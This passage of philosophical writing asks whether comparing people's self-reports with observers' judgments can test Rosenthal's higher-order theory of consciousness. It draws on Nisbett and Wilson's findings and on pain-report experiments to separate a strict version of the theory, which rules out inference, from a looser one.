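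A self-advantage doesn't support direct access either. Suppose a woman reads her private diary and works out that she has been angry with her brother for months. She has evidence that nobody else has seen, so she will be more accurate than any observer, but her conclusion plainly seems to her to be inferred. Rosenthal's condition concerns how a thought appears to the person who has it, which accuracy doesn't measure. Researchers would have to ask subjects whether the answer came to them at once or whether they worked it out. Their replies would also be self-reports, but here the researchers want to know how things seem to the subject.

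Mistaken reports aren't much of a problem for Rosenthal's theory. Rosenthal and Weisberg cite Nisbett and Wilson's findings as evidence that people are sometimes conscious of themselves as being in states they aren't in. They use this to argue against the idea that consciousness works like an inner sense that monitors the mind.

Other philosophers can set a stricter condition. *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* gives both versions, in which the higher-order state must not arise, or must not *seem* to arise, by inference or observation. The comparison with observers could more easily count against a theory that rules out actual inference. If subjects and observers were right about the subjects' feelings in the same cases, and made the same mistakes in the others, that would be evidence that the subjects inferred what they were feeling. On the strict theory, the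 thoughts behind those reports could not then be what made the feelings conscious. If subjects did better than a well-informed observer, that would rule out inference from public evidence alone, but they could still have inferred their feelings from inner speech or a sinking stomach.

Most of the existing comparisons don't test even the strict theory, because they concern the causes of mental states. "I dislike her" is a thought about a mental state, and "I dislike her because of the coffee" adds a claim about its cause. A woman could be directly aware of her dislike and wrong about the coffee. The experiments with electric shocks come closer, because people were reporting how much pain they felt. But comparing those reports with an observer's would require a measure of felt pain that didn't depend on asking the person, and a skin response is a doubtful substitute.
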